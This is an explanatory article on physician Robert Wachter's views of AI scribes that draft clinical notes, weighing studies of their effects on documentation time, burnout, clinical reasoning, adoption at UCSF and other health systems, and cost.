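# Robert Wachter's views on AI scribes and clinical documentation

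## Wachter, the electronic record and what an AI scribe does

An AI scribe is software that records a visit between doctor and patient, with the patient's consent, and drafts the doctor's note. Some hospitals and vendors call it an ambient scribe or a digital scribe. The note is the doctor's written account of the visit. Other people depend on it too, including the next clinician to see the patient, the insurer, officials who measure quality, and lawyers if the patient sues. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), thinks AI scribes are the right place for medicine to start using generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. He also thinks that he and others oversold the time scribes would save, that doctors will read the drafts less carefully as they come to trust the software, and that a doctor who stops writing notes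 may lose some of the thinking that went into them.

### Career and interests

Wachter chairs UCSF's Department of Medicine and came to technology through hospital organisation and patient safety. He studied political science and then medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, trained at UCSF in the first years of AIDS, and in 1996 coined the word "hospitalist" for a general physician who specialises in caring for hospital inpatients. His UCSF faculty profile, *Robert Wachter, MD*, credits him with 300 articles, six books and the 2004 John M. Eisenberg Award, the top American honour in patient safety. One of the books, *The Digital Doctor* (2015), is about medicine's move from paper to the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and messages. Another, *A Giant Leap*, published in February 2026, is about AI in health care. According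 to Ford's *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?*, he worked on it for 18 months, more or less as a journalist, and interviewed about 110 people. He claims no technical expertise and is interested in how new tools affect the health system.

The Doctors Company's *Our Leadership* lists Wachter as a board member of the company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States. He chairs its Patient Safety Committee and is vice chair of its foundation. He was already on the board when HIT Consultant (2019) reported that he had championed a research partnership between the insurer and UCSF. A malpractice insurer wants accurate notes that stand up in court, so this outside post gives him no obvious reason to promote scribes and, if it influences him at all, probably makes him more cautious about them. His job at UCSF gives him a reason to favor them, because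 UCSF has given all its doctors access to an AI scribe, and when he describes how well that has gone he is reporting on his own institution.

### How the electronic record swelled the note

American medicine computerised late but quickly. In *AI and the Biggest Experiment in Medicine*, an episode of The Doctor's Art, Wachter recalls that fewer than one in ten US hospitals had an electronic health record (EHR) in 2008, and that more than nine in ten did seven or eight years later. The federal government paid for much of the change. In *AI* (2026), an interview for the podcast of the health-policy organisation KFF, he says that the government more or less bribed doctors and hospitals to take part. Wachter had welcomed computerisation because, after a decade of work on patient safety, he expected it to eliminate illegible handwriting and bring clinical decision support, meaning software that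 suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments.

*The Digital Doctor* describes his disappointment. Its central case is a child at UCSF who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic and survived by luck. Wachter says the error could not have happened on paper. Staff could see that the number of pills was absurd, but they gave them anyway because the computer showed the order and they trusted it over their own judgment.

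The damage to the clinical note was slower and affected nearly every doctor. Wachter gives his fullest account of it in Medical Economics' *Are AI scribes the first tech physicians actually like?* (2026). When he kept notes on paper, he could write whatever he wanted, during the visit or after it, and still look at the patient. The EHR let other people monitor his notes and insist on what they contained. He names his own boss, Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older Americans), the private insurer UnitedHealthcare, his malpractice lawyer and the people who measure quality. They asked for more, and the note filled up with checkboxes.

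Money drove much of this. US health systems count a doctor's billable work in relative value units (RVUs), and a note that documents more can support a bigger bill. In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap, and Medicine's Next* (2026), Wachter says the new systems prompted doctors to record, for example, that they had counselled the patient about seat belts and examined nine parts of the body. He repeatedly says in interviews that this made the doctor an expensive, grumpy data-entry clerk. He thinks it takes doctors' attention as well as their time, since a doctor who is busy entering data is only half listening.

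Doctors also took the work home. The evening hours they spend on notes and messages after clinic are usually called "pajama time", and Wachter told Ford that for many doctors it comes to two hours a night. Notes account for only part of that time. Hospitals later opened online portals where patients could read their own test results, with no help interpreting them except a button for messaging the doctor, which patients used. Over the same years, burnout, the work-related exhaustion and detachment that researchers measure by questionnaire, rose steeply. Wachter wrote *The Digital Doctor* partly to understand why.

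In these interviews Wachter argues from experience and gives no figures for how much longer notes became. He told KFF that people unfairly blame the software for the whole problem, and that the onlookers, such as insurers, were the bigger part of it. If he is right, an AI scribe spares the doctor the typing but doesn't remove the cause, because insurers still want everything in the note that they wanted before. Wachter seems to accept this, since he says the scribe's note must follow a very particular format and that writing it perhaps also takes a grasp of the billing and coding rules.

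He has also revised his view of the EHR. He told KFF that he had been wrong to see it as the solution, when it was the foundation. Other industries had to digitize their information before anyone could build Netflix or Uber on it, and the EHR did this for medicine. It stored records very well. Alex Smith, a physician who hosts GeriPal, a podcast on the care of older people, with Eric Widera, said in April 2024 that he would not go back to paper, and Wachter agreed that the EHR had done more good than harm.

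Older software could process a blood count or a kidney test but could do almost nothing with a doctor's prose, which contains much of what matters in a patient's record. Wachter dates the change to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and he first tried it. ChatGPT could process ordinary language and reply in it, and he immediately thought it might fix some of the problems the EHR had created.

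### The human scribes

UCSF had already freed some doctors from typing by hiring human scribes. Wachter told Smith at the end of 2025 that, until about three years earlier, UCSF had used about a hundred of them for its busiest clinic doctors. Most were college students hoping to go to medical school. They sat in the room and typed while the doctor and patient talked, and UCSF paid the company that supplied them $30 an hour, or $240 for an eight-hour clinic day.

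Wachter finds it absurd and funny that medicine hired extra people to enter data into its new computers, when other industries had used computers to cut staff. But the arrangement worked. Patients had a doctor who looked at them, and doctors were so pleased that one who faced losing a scribe protested that he or she would miss the young person's company.

All hundred student scribe jobs are gone. Wachter judges that the AI scribe does the work about as well as the students did, at a fraction of the price. This is an administrator's impression, and he offers no side-by-side test, but the comparison is fair. Before the software replaced them, the students had shown that someone without a medical degree could turn a conversation into a usable note, provided that a doctor reviewed it.

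### What happens in a visit with an AI scribe

Suppose a patient comes to clinic with chest pain. The doctor first asks for consent to record, and a few patients dislike the idea. If the patient agrees, the doctor starts a recording on a phone, which synchronises with the EHR, and can watch the patient's face instead of a screen while they talk. During the physical examination, the doctor has to speak the findings aloud because a microphone cannot pick up what the doctor sees and feels. Wachter admits this is a little weird for anyone who has never done it.

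The software then converts the speech to text, a step that long predates AI scribes. Wachter told Medical Economics that a scribe that produced only a transcript would be "entirely worthless". In an example he gave on the publication's podcast, a patient mentions chest pain, digresses into a recipe for focaccia, and brings up shortness of breath five minutes later. The two symptoms belong together in the note, since a doctor who reads about one needs to know about the other. With only a transcript, somebody would still have to read it all, cut what is irrelevant, connect the symptoms and write the note. "Worthless" is perhaps too strong, because a doctor can check a note against a transcript, but a transcript alone would only replace the work of typing with editing.

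Generative AI then does what Wachter calls the real magic. The model picks out the clinically relevant statements and groups them under the headings that doctors expect. The usual layout is the SOAP note, which stands for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. The note puts the chest pain and the breathlessness together and leaves out the focaccia.

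Deciding what to omit is harder than it looks in the example. Wachter told Smith in 2024 that vendors would probably set their programs to leave out chat about grandchildren or tennis, but that many doctors like having such details in the note because they help them remember who the patient is. Relevance also depends on the reader. A cardiologist and a primary care doctor need different notes, and Wachter says current tools only partly handle that difference.

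The doctor then reads the draft and corrects it. This clinician review, often called the "human in the loop", is meant to catch two kinds of error in particular. A hallucination is a statement in the draft that nothing in the visit supports, such as a drug the patient does not take. An omission is a clinically relevant detail that came up in the visit but is missing from the draft. Automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, works against the review. Finally, the doctor signs the note, taking responsibility for the text. Wachter told Smith that billing and malpractice law will keep a human in the loop for longer than one might expect, because both call for a person's name on the page.

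Wachter uses an AI scribe himself. He told KFF that on the wards, when a patient has a long history to tell, he asks permission to use the software on his phone to document the conversation while he pays attention to the patient. Earlier, in the spring of 2024, he had tried to defeat a scribe that UCSF was using by playing the most exasperating patient he could. He talked about the weather and his granddaughter, briefly mentioned chest pain, and moved on to his urination. The software still produced a coherent SOAP note, as if, he told Smith, he had been "a rational and linear patient".

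It was a good, hard test of the sorting step because he was trying to make the scribe fail. But it was a single conversation, and he played the patient himself. The note's coherence impressed him, but a coherent note can still be inaccurate if it leaves out a symptom or invents one.

### From guarded hope to optimism

Wachter was hopeful about generative AI well before that test. In *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?*, Brynjolfsson and Wachter (2023) started from the "productivity paradox", a term that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson had coined thirty years earlier for the long delay between the arrival of a powerful technology and any gain in productivity. They argued that generative AI might shorten the delay in medicine, partly because it improves so quickly and partly because health care was finally ready for it. When Wachter discussed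 the article with Colliver (2023), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care*, he already listed clinical notes among the early uses and warned that doctors must stay alert when using the technology.

In April 2024 Wachter told Smith that AI excited him much more than it scared him over the short and medium term, especially in health care, but that he had no idea where it led in the long run and worried about that a lot. By the end of 2025 he had mostly stopped hedging. Introducing him for a second interview, Smith remembered him as having been on the fence the year before. Wachter remembered leaning slightly toward optimism, and even that may understate it, because in 2024 he had also said he had no doubt that these tools would make care better, safer and cheaper. His view did change, but by less than Smith's description suggests.

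He gives several reasons for the change. Hallucinations had become rarer, and hospitals had more robust ways of choosing what to buy and had started with low-risk jobs such as notes and summaries. He told Tradeoffs, in *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), that the rapid adoption of scribes was itself a sign that the industry had learned from its blunders with the EHR. He also considers American health care so broken that it could hardly get worse. He relies heavily on this last point in *A Giant Leap*, writing that "AI doesn't have to be perfect to be better" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's *A Giant Leap*). It is a good reason to try something new but a much weaker reason to believe that any particular tool works, which has to be judged by examining the tool itself.

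Wachter became more optimistic overall, but he lowered one of his expectations for scribes. In April 2024 he predicted that they would save doctors a significant amount of time. In March 2026 he told Medical Economics that they save a little time.

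## What scribes do for doctors' time, attention and burnout

Wachter stayed enthusiastic about scribes after lowering his estimate of the time they save, because his case for them depends mainly on attention. Doctors only half listen while they type, and a scribe takes over the typing. Doctor and patient both like the visit better, and care probably improves too, since a doctor who is listening is more likely to ask the right questions. Wachter told Medical Economics that he believes care improves in this way but that it is "hard to prove".

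### Whether doctors pay more attention

The evidence for the earlier steps comes mostly from doctors' own reports. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 263 clinicians in six American health systems before they got a scribe made by the company Abridge and again after 30 days. Their average rating of how well they could give patients their undivided attention rose from 6.51 to 8.56 on a ten-point scale. That is a large change, but the survey made it easy to answer favorably. It had no comparison group and was not anonymous, and the second round began the questions with the words "With Abridge", which invited clinicians to credit the product. One author worked for Abridge, although the two who did the statistics took no money from the company.

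Opinion was slightly more divided in the longer interviews with 22 Californian doctors for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), where 38 of the 56 comments about engagement with patients were positive.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes interviews with 20 patients at the University of Wisconsin, who found their clinicians more present and reported clearer explanations and more open-ended questions. Asking such questions is one way that better listening could lead to better care, the last step in Wachter's argument. But the researchers invited 856 patients to get those 20, and people who volunteer to discuss their doctor's software may not be typical. An ISRCTN trial-registry entry, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, describes a stronger test, which randomly gives some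 doctors a scribe and compares their patients' experience with that of other doctors' patients. None of this work measures whether doctors diagnose or treat anyone better, so the last step remains a plausible guess on Wachter's part.

### From ten minutes a visit to 40 seconds

In April 2024 Wachter told Smith that scribes would largely solve the documentation burden. He added that doctors at UCSF now complained less about notes than about patients' messages. By March 2026 he thought he and others had "probably overhyped" scribes. They had expected scribes to save five or ten minutes a visit, he told Medical Economics, but the real saving was much smaller. He also thought it "a little strong" to say that scribes could reverse pajama time, because they do nothing about patients' messages.

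Six days after that interview appeared, the medical journal JAMA published a study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues of the time scribes save at five academic medical centres, including UCSF. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* used EHR activity data for 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. Rotenstein works in the department that Wachter chairs, but the findings are hardly favourable to scribes.

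They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. If they had only compared adopters before and after, they might have credited the scribe with the effect of a quiet season or a new billing rule. They might also have mistaken an existing difference for an effect of the scribe if they had only compared adopters with everyone else.

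For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters' documentation fell from 2.68 hours to 2.57, while non-adopters' rose from 2.55 hours to 2.66. Each change was about 7 minutes, so adopters saved about 13 minutes relative to non-adopters. These raw averages are crude, partly because the "after" period starts for everybody at an institution when the first clinician there gets the tool. The saving was 16.0 minutes (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) in the full statistical model, which compares each clinician with his or her own earlier record and adjusts for the month and the number of visits.

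The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel if neither had used scribes. Rotenstein and colleagues found mostly parallel trends in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't exclude every other explanation. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to adopt, and some may have signed up just when they had resolved to get their notes under control.

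Total EHR time fell by 13.4 minutes. Work outside scheduled hours, the closest measure of pajama time, fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Some alternative analyses did show a significant drop, so scribes may help a little in the evening.

A doctor who sees three patients an hour has 24 visits in eight hours, so a saving of 16 minutes is 40 seconds a visit. Wachter and his colleagues had hoped for five to ten minutes a visit, or two to four hours a day. But the adopters had spent only 2.68 hours on documentation before using scribes, so the low estimate required removing three quarters of that work, and the high estimate exceeded all of it. Many academic doctors see patients more slowly, but even at two visits an hour, the hoped-for saving would have been between half and nearly all of their documentation time. Wachter and his colleagues could have known from the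 start that their estimate was too high.

The 16 minutes is an average over everyone who received access, including clinicians who rarely or never used the scribe. Only 32% of adopters were known to use it in at least half their visits. These frequent users saved 27.3 minutes, or 68 seconds a visit at three visits an hour, compared with 9.8 minutes for the other adopters. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes and surgical specialists saved 7.0. Requiring heavier use might not save everyone 27 minutes, because the heavy users may be the people whose visits suit the software.

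Wachter attributes the shortfall to doctors spending some of the saved time talking with patients. This could explain why they don't go home much earlier, but not why notes still take almost as long. If a doctor spent five minutes talking instead of typing, the EHR would still record five minutes less documentation. A more likely reason is that doctors have to read and correct the drafts. The Californian doctors in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* were largely negative about the drafts' accuracy and style, and complained especially about their length and the editing they needed.

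Doctors are also poor judges of how much time scribes save them. UCSF reported on a study led by Julia Adler-Milstein of more than 300 UCSF physicians, 86.5% of whom thought the scribe had cut their documentation time. The measured savings were modest and did not correlate strongly with what the physicians believed. Most of the savings went to those who had previously spent the longest on their notes.

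### The randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial by Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or no new tool for two months from November 2024. Random assignment meant the results didn't depend on which doctors chose to adopt a scribe. Nabla users' time in notes fell by 9.5% relative to the control group. DAX users' time fell by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

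Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) reports that the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds after physicians got Nabla. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since a 9.5% saving on the original time is only about 26 seconds. Here too, a five-minute saving would have been more than the whole note took. But the physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was nearly a minute and a half per scribe-drafted note, which a doctor might well notice.

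The Wisconsin trial had fewer participants, but they used the scribe more. Afshar and Baumann's team randomly assigned 66 practitioners to receive an Abridge scribe in week 1, week 7 or week 13 of a 24-week trial. In this stepped-wedge design, everyone eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Practitioners typically used the scribe for 71% of their notes and spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. That is close to the 16 minutes in the JAMA study and makes it less likely that the JAMA result was due to which doctors chose to use a scribe.

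The same trial gives only weak evidence that scribes reduce evening work. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), a summary of a talk on the trial, reports an average saving of 30 minutes in work outside working hours. Afshar and Baumann explain in their slides that the way they standardised the data produced some artificial extreme values. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. Yet practitioners interviewed afterwards described after-hours work as "rare".

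Meta-analyses leave the size of the time saving uncertain. *Beyond Time Saved* cites one of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the results varied widely and the studies were generally of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, another meta-analysis, found a small average saving in documentation time, with a confidence interval that runs from a large saving to a moderate increase. The best guess from the individual studies is that a typical user saves 15 to 20 minutes a day, so Wachter's "a little" is about right.

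### Burnout

The reported effects on burnout are far larger. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk et al., 2025) surveyed clinicians in scribe pilots at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At Mass General Brigham, the share with burnout fell from 52.6% to 30.7% in 84 days. Emory asked instead whether documentation had a positive effect on well-being, and the share who said it did rose from 1.6% to 32.3%. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, a senior author, told Medical Economics that "literally no other intervention in our field" affects burnout this much.

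The survey is too weak to support so strong a conclusion. At Mass General Brigham, 873 clinicians joined the pilot, but only 192 (22.0%) answered both the first and the last survey. At Emory, You and colleagues could match the answers of only 62 out of 557 (11.1%). Neither site had a control group. Doctors who liked the scribe had more reason to keep answering, and doctors who volunteered when they were most exhausted might have recovered somewhat without it. You and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be a best case.

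Among the 192 people who responded at Mass General Brigham, the number with burnout fell from 101 to 59, a drop of about 22 percentage points. If burnout did not change among the 681 who did not respond, the drop across the whole pilot was roughly 5 points. Respondents' intention to leave their jobs hardly changed. In the six-system survey, which also had no control group, Olson and colleagues found a smaller drop in burnout, from 51.9% to 38.8%.

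The randomised trials provide some evidence that scribes reduce burnout. In Wisconsin, where practitioners completed 99.7% of the surveys, the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and the trial found a 20% reduction in its overall burnout score. At UCLA, where burnout was a secondary outcome, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a four-point scale among DAX users and by 0.23 among Nabla users, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review, mentions a third randomised trial, in which doctors used two scribes in turn. That trial also found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

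DAX saved its users no measurable time, but they still felt less exhausted, as one would expect if Wachter is right that the benefit lies mainly in how the visit feels. Mishuris drew a similar conclusion from the JAMA study, saying in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the modest savings in time were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". But attention is only one possible explanation. Doctors may also be relieved not to have to remember everything until the evening, or may simply enjoy a new tool. The doctors in these trials all knew whether they had a scribe, and they reported their own burnout, so hope and novelty could account for part of the improvement. Other hospitals may not see the same result, because the prediction intervals for burnout in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals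 Interacting With AI*, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, include no effect.

### What typing was good for

Wachter thinks the biggest potential downside of scribes is that doctors lose the thinking they used to do while they typed. Writing a note made him go back over the visit, and he sometimes realised he had forgotten to ask something. His example in Medical Economics is whether the patient has a pet at home, which can matter when a doctor is looking for the cause of a cough or an infection. As early as 2024 he told Smith that he was "repackaging my thinking" when he put a note together, but only in passing, and he went on to say how stupid it was that doctors spent so much time documenting.

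The worry complicates his argument about attention, because a scribe frees the doctor's mind during the visit but takes away a chance to think afterward. A doctor who listens better may also forget fewer questions during the visit. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and Wachter told Medical Economics that he had not seen a really good study of this.

In 1978 the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed that people remember words better when they produce them from a cue than when they read them, a finding known as the generation effect. It suggests that a doctor who writes a note will remember the patient better than one who reads a draft. But remembering a word is very different from noticing a gap in a medical history, so the experiments lend Wachter's idea only modest support.

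A general surgeon at Mass General Brigham who was praising the software told You and colleagues that editing a draft was a nuisance but "somewhat mindless work", whereas writing the text from scratch hours later "requires more thinking". The surgeon had no energy left for that thinking on a busy afternoon and was glad to avoid it. This supports Wachter's premise that writing demands more thought than reviewing. It also suggests that Wachter is comparing the draft with an unusually good alternative, since many doctors used to write their notes late and tired, after the patient had gone home.

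The loss may even appear as a benefit in surveys. Olson and colleagues asked clinicians to rate how mentally demanding it was to write their notes on a ten-point scale, and the average fell from 6.84 to 4.38. Much of that effort was surely clerical, but some of it may have been clinical reasoning, and the question doesn't distinguish between them.

Other doctors find that the draft helps their thinking. A neurologist in the Mass General Brigham pilot said that the draft often had a more complete history and plan than he or she would have written, and a paediatrician used it mainly to check that nothing had been forgotten. Both were talking about things that came up in the visit. A scribe that only records cannot supply the answer to a question nobody asked, but some products now also flag gaps in care, which might prompt the doctor to ask.

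Wachter says that doctors are choosing to use scribes and accepting the tradeoff, although some at UCSF refuse because they value the writing. Their choice is weak evidence of how much is lost, since a doctor is unlikely to notice a question that never came to mind. The issue is most serious for residents, who are still in training and learn partly by writing notes. The 37 residents with scribes in the JAMA study spent 94 minutes less on documentation per eight scheduled hours, by far the largest reduction of any group. Rotenstein and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that the effect on what residents learn is unknown.

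## Why he would start with scribes, and their use at UCSF and elsewhere

Wachter also thinks scribes were the right AI tool for medicine to adopt first, because doctors and hospitals could get used to generative AI on a job where its mistakes do little damage.

### Notes before diagnosis

Medical Economics' *The AI tool physicians actually love* (2026) describes Wachter's two-by-two matrix, which sorts possible uses of AI by how hard the task is for the software and how much harm an error can do. Notes go in the easy and fairly safe corner, since the doctor can usually correct a mistake before signing. Diagnosis goes in the opposite corner, because it is hard and a wrong answer can kill someone. He therefore calls scribes the "training wheels" of medical AI. In Medical Economics he also compares them to cruise control, which drivers had long before driverless cars. UCSF planned its own start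 in the same way. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *UCSF Health's AI chief zeroing in on 'keyboard liberation'*, Sara Murray, its chief health AI officer, wanted to begin with high-impact, lower-risk uses.

Wachter draws the lesson from the first wave of medical AI, in the 1970s and 1980s, whose founders went straight to diagnosis. When he interviewed some of them for *The Digital Doctor*, they told him they had known diagnosis was hard but had found it the most interesting problem. Their programs followed if-then rules, which he told Medical Economics can handle a sore throat and swollen lymph nodes but not a patient who has five complaints and takes nine drugs. Records were on paper, so someone also had to retype the data into the computer. The programs then went unused for 20 years, he told Smith.

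Wachter considers the choice of diagnosis the biggest mistake, but the other obstacles would have stopped a more modest project too. No program in 1980 could have turned a conversation into a note. That became easy only with large language models, which could also attempt a diagnosis. The early programs also sometimes gave good answers. In a 1979 study by Victor Yu and colleagues, specialists judged antibiotic choices without knowing who had made them, and rated those of MYCIN, a Stanford program, at least as highly as those of Stanford faculty. Hospitals still never adopted it for routine care. The history is better evidence that a tool has to fit into doctors' work than that diagnosis has to come late. Wachter's point about harm is stronger and doesn't depend on what went wrong in 1980, although a wrong dose in a note can still mislead the next prescriber.

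He also expects early success to build trust. He told KFF that AI will inevitably kill a patient at some point, and that hospitals need a "reservoir of trust" by then. With that trust, people might accept that the old system would have killed ten patients in the same situation. He thinks AI in medicine would have ended if a hospital had started by letting AI recommend cancer treatments and somebody had died.

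Wachter is enthusiastic about scribes, but he described them to Tradeoffs as "a single, it's not a home run", meaning a modest gain. For him the home run is clinical decision support, which he expects to bring most of the benefit to patients' health. He thinks the scribe's biggest contribution may turn out to be making doctors receptive to such tools.

The scribe companies are moving toward decision support. In Axios' *Health systems embrace AI scribes as business booms* (2025), Shiv Rao, the chief executive of Abridge, said decision support was on the company's road map but not yet available. Abridge now has a tool that answers clinicians' questions using the patient's chart and the medical literature. HIT Consultant reports that more than half of eligible Abridge clinicians use it each month, and that queries per clinician tripled within two months. Futurum's *Abridge Brings Clinical AI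 to Every Clinician, Not Just Early Adopters* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company let hospitals extend the tool to clinicians who write their notes without Abridge's scribe.

But many doctors did not need to use a scribe before they trusted AI. Wachter was asking GPT-4 about his ward patients in April 2024, when by his count only 40 UCSF clinic doctors had a scribe. He now asks OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, what might be wrong with a patient. Doctors who trust a scribe may also trust other AI tools more than they should. A well-written note doesn't show that the same company's software can choose a cancer drug, and the overdose in *The Digital Doctor* happened because staff trusted a computer too much. Decision-support software will need its own trials before doctors can trust it.

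### From 40 doctors to 70% at UCSF

UCSF began offering scribes in August 2023. Marmon's *The Future is Now* announced a contract with Ambience Healthcare, a San Francisco company, for a first group of 100 physicians in outpatient clinics and two paediatric emergency departments. In April 2024 Wachter told Smith that 40 of UCSF's busiest clinic doctors were using a scribe and that everyone would be using one within two years. In December 2024 UCSF built the Ambience scribe into its EHR and offered it to all eligible clinic physicians.

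Counts from the following months depend on who is included. In February 2025 Murray told UCSF (2025) that about 575 of 1,700 eligible physicians had completed the training, and told Axios that 800 of 2,000 eligible clinicians, or 40%, were using scribes. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) counted 698 adopters among 1,565 UCSF physicians by April 2025, or 44.6%, in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*.

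In March 2026 Wachter told Medical Economics that all of UCSF's 3,000 to 4,000 doctors had access to an AI scribe, that about 70% used one, and that about 90% of those users loved it. These are his own round figures. The published studies of UCSF end in 2025 and show a lower share of doctors using scribes, but use was rising fast enough to make 70% believable a year later. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) found a figure similar to his 90%, with 90.9% of the clinicians who answered a survey saying they would be disappointed to lose their scribe. But only 22.1% of those surveyed answered, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply. Wachter's 90% also leaves out doctors who tried a scribe and gave it up. His figures imply that about 63% of all UCSF doctors love using one.

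His prediction was a good forecast of how fast scribes would spread. The number of users went from 40 to somewhere between 2,100 and 2,800 in two years, although UCSF required nobody to take part. The prediction was wrong if "everyone" meant every doctor, since three in ten still don't use a scribe.

Users don't record every patient, though. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), the UCSF study that Adler-Milstein led, found that physicians used the scribe in an average of 58.7% of their visits during the first 12 weeks. If 70% of UCSF's doctors used it at that rate and all saw similar numbers of patients, scribes would draft about four in ten notes.

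### Doctors and patients who decline

Wachter thinks the remaining 30% have a mixture of reasons. Some are content with the way they have worked for 20 years, and the software takes a little effort to learn. Some tried it, found errors and stopped trusting it. He expects it to be more useful to a primary care doctor who takes long histories than to a specialist who asks a fixed series of questions and mostly ticks boxes. Others dislike speaking their examination findings aloud, or want to keep doing the thinking that goes into writing notes.

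Experience at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system based in California, supports only part of this explanation. Uptake there was highest in mental health, primary care and emergency medicine, where clinicians write the most, according to Medical Economics. But neither age nor years in practice correlated with successful adoption, so long-standing habits may matter less than Wachter thinks.

Some doctors use a scribe for only part of the note. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, uses the scribe's draft of the patient's history but writes the assessment and plan herself. She explains in workshop slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice* (2026) that writing is part of how she thinks through a case. A count of scribe users would presumably include her, even though she still does the part of the work that Wachter fears losing.

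Patients can decline too. UCSF's clinicians must ask the patient and anyone else in the room before they record. UCSF Health tells patients that they can refuse or ask for a pause, that it deletes recordings within 30 days and that it does not use them for research or training. Patients cannot have a copy, and UCSF generally doesn't let them make their own recording. Rules vary elsewhere. Abridge and Nabla suggest that clinicians tell patients about the scribe, but they leave the decision to the hospital.

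Wachter says a few patients are "a little creeped out" by the recording. In the UCLA trial, fewer than 10% declined to be recorded, while about two thirds of the patients Kaiser surveyed said they were comfortable with the technology. The groups differ, but the gap suggests that some people agree without being comfortable, perhaps because it is awkward to refuse their own doctor.

### Kaiser Permanente and the rest of the country

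Kaiser moved faster than UCSF. Rick Campbell, a vice president of its medical group, told Axios in February 2025 that at least 65 to 70% of its physicians were using "some elements" of Abridge's scribe, which may include very light use. An analysis cited by Medical Economics counted 7,260 Kaiser physicians and more than 2.5 million visits over the 14 months ending in December 2024. That is about 345 visits per physician, perhaps a month's work for a busy primary care doctor, although many must have started partway through.

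Use was lower at other systems. In the same month, 44% of eligible physicians at UC Davis Health and 26% of eligible clinicians at Providence, a large hospital chain, were using a scribe. UC Davis Health's *AI scribe tool now available to all attending physicians* (2025) put its total at 370 physicians that October, only 20 more than in February, with another 200 about to join. At Vanderbilt University, 1,223 clinicians had used a scribe by the end of March 2025, but scribes had contributed to only 20.1% of visit notes.

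Fierce Healthcare's *Sharp HealthCare, MaineHealth, other large systems share ROI impact from Abridge* cites a report by Bain & Company and KLAS Research, which found that about one in five health care providers nationally had fully rolled out a scribe and another two in five were running pilots. Wachter told KFF that UCSF may be a little ahead of the curve because it is in San Francisco, but judging by the national figures, it seems to be well ahead.

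### What a scribe earns and what it costs

Wachter says a scribe "probably kind of pays for itself" through extra visits and saved time. The best evidence from his own institution, UCSF, comes from Holmgren and colleagues, who compared changes in billing among adopters and non-adopters. Relative to non-adopters, adopters gained 1.81 RVUs and saw 0.80 more patients a week. Insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims. At Medicare's 2025 rate of roughly $32 per RVU, the gain is worth $3,044 per physician over 52 weeks. UCSF had set no productivity targets, so these doctors did the additional work voluntarily. They also chose when to adopt, and some may have done so just as they were expanding their practice.

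Wachter is right to say "kind of", because whether $3,044 a year covers the cost depends on the scribe. The gain works out at $254 a month. Medical Economics puts mid-range products such as Nabla at over $100 a month, and those with deep links to the EHR at several hundred. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota gives a range of $300 to $500, which is more than the UCSF gain. The five-centre JAMA study by Rotenstein and colleagues found a smaller gain of $167 a month. Both studies used Medicare's rates, and private insurers often pay more, but seeing extra patients also costs money.

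He puts more weight on keeping doctors. In February 2026 he, Lisa Rotenstein and David Bates argued in JAMA Internal Medicine that the usual calculations miss what matters most. According to Medical Economics, they leave out lower malpractice risk, better retention of patients and the cost of replacing physicians who burn out and leave. Replacing one primary care physician costs from $500,000 to more than $1 million. Scribes for 200 doctors, at $5,000 each a year, cost $1 million a year, so they would pay for themselves if they kept one or two of those doctors from leaving each year.

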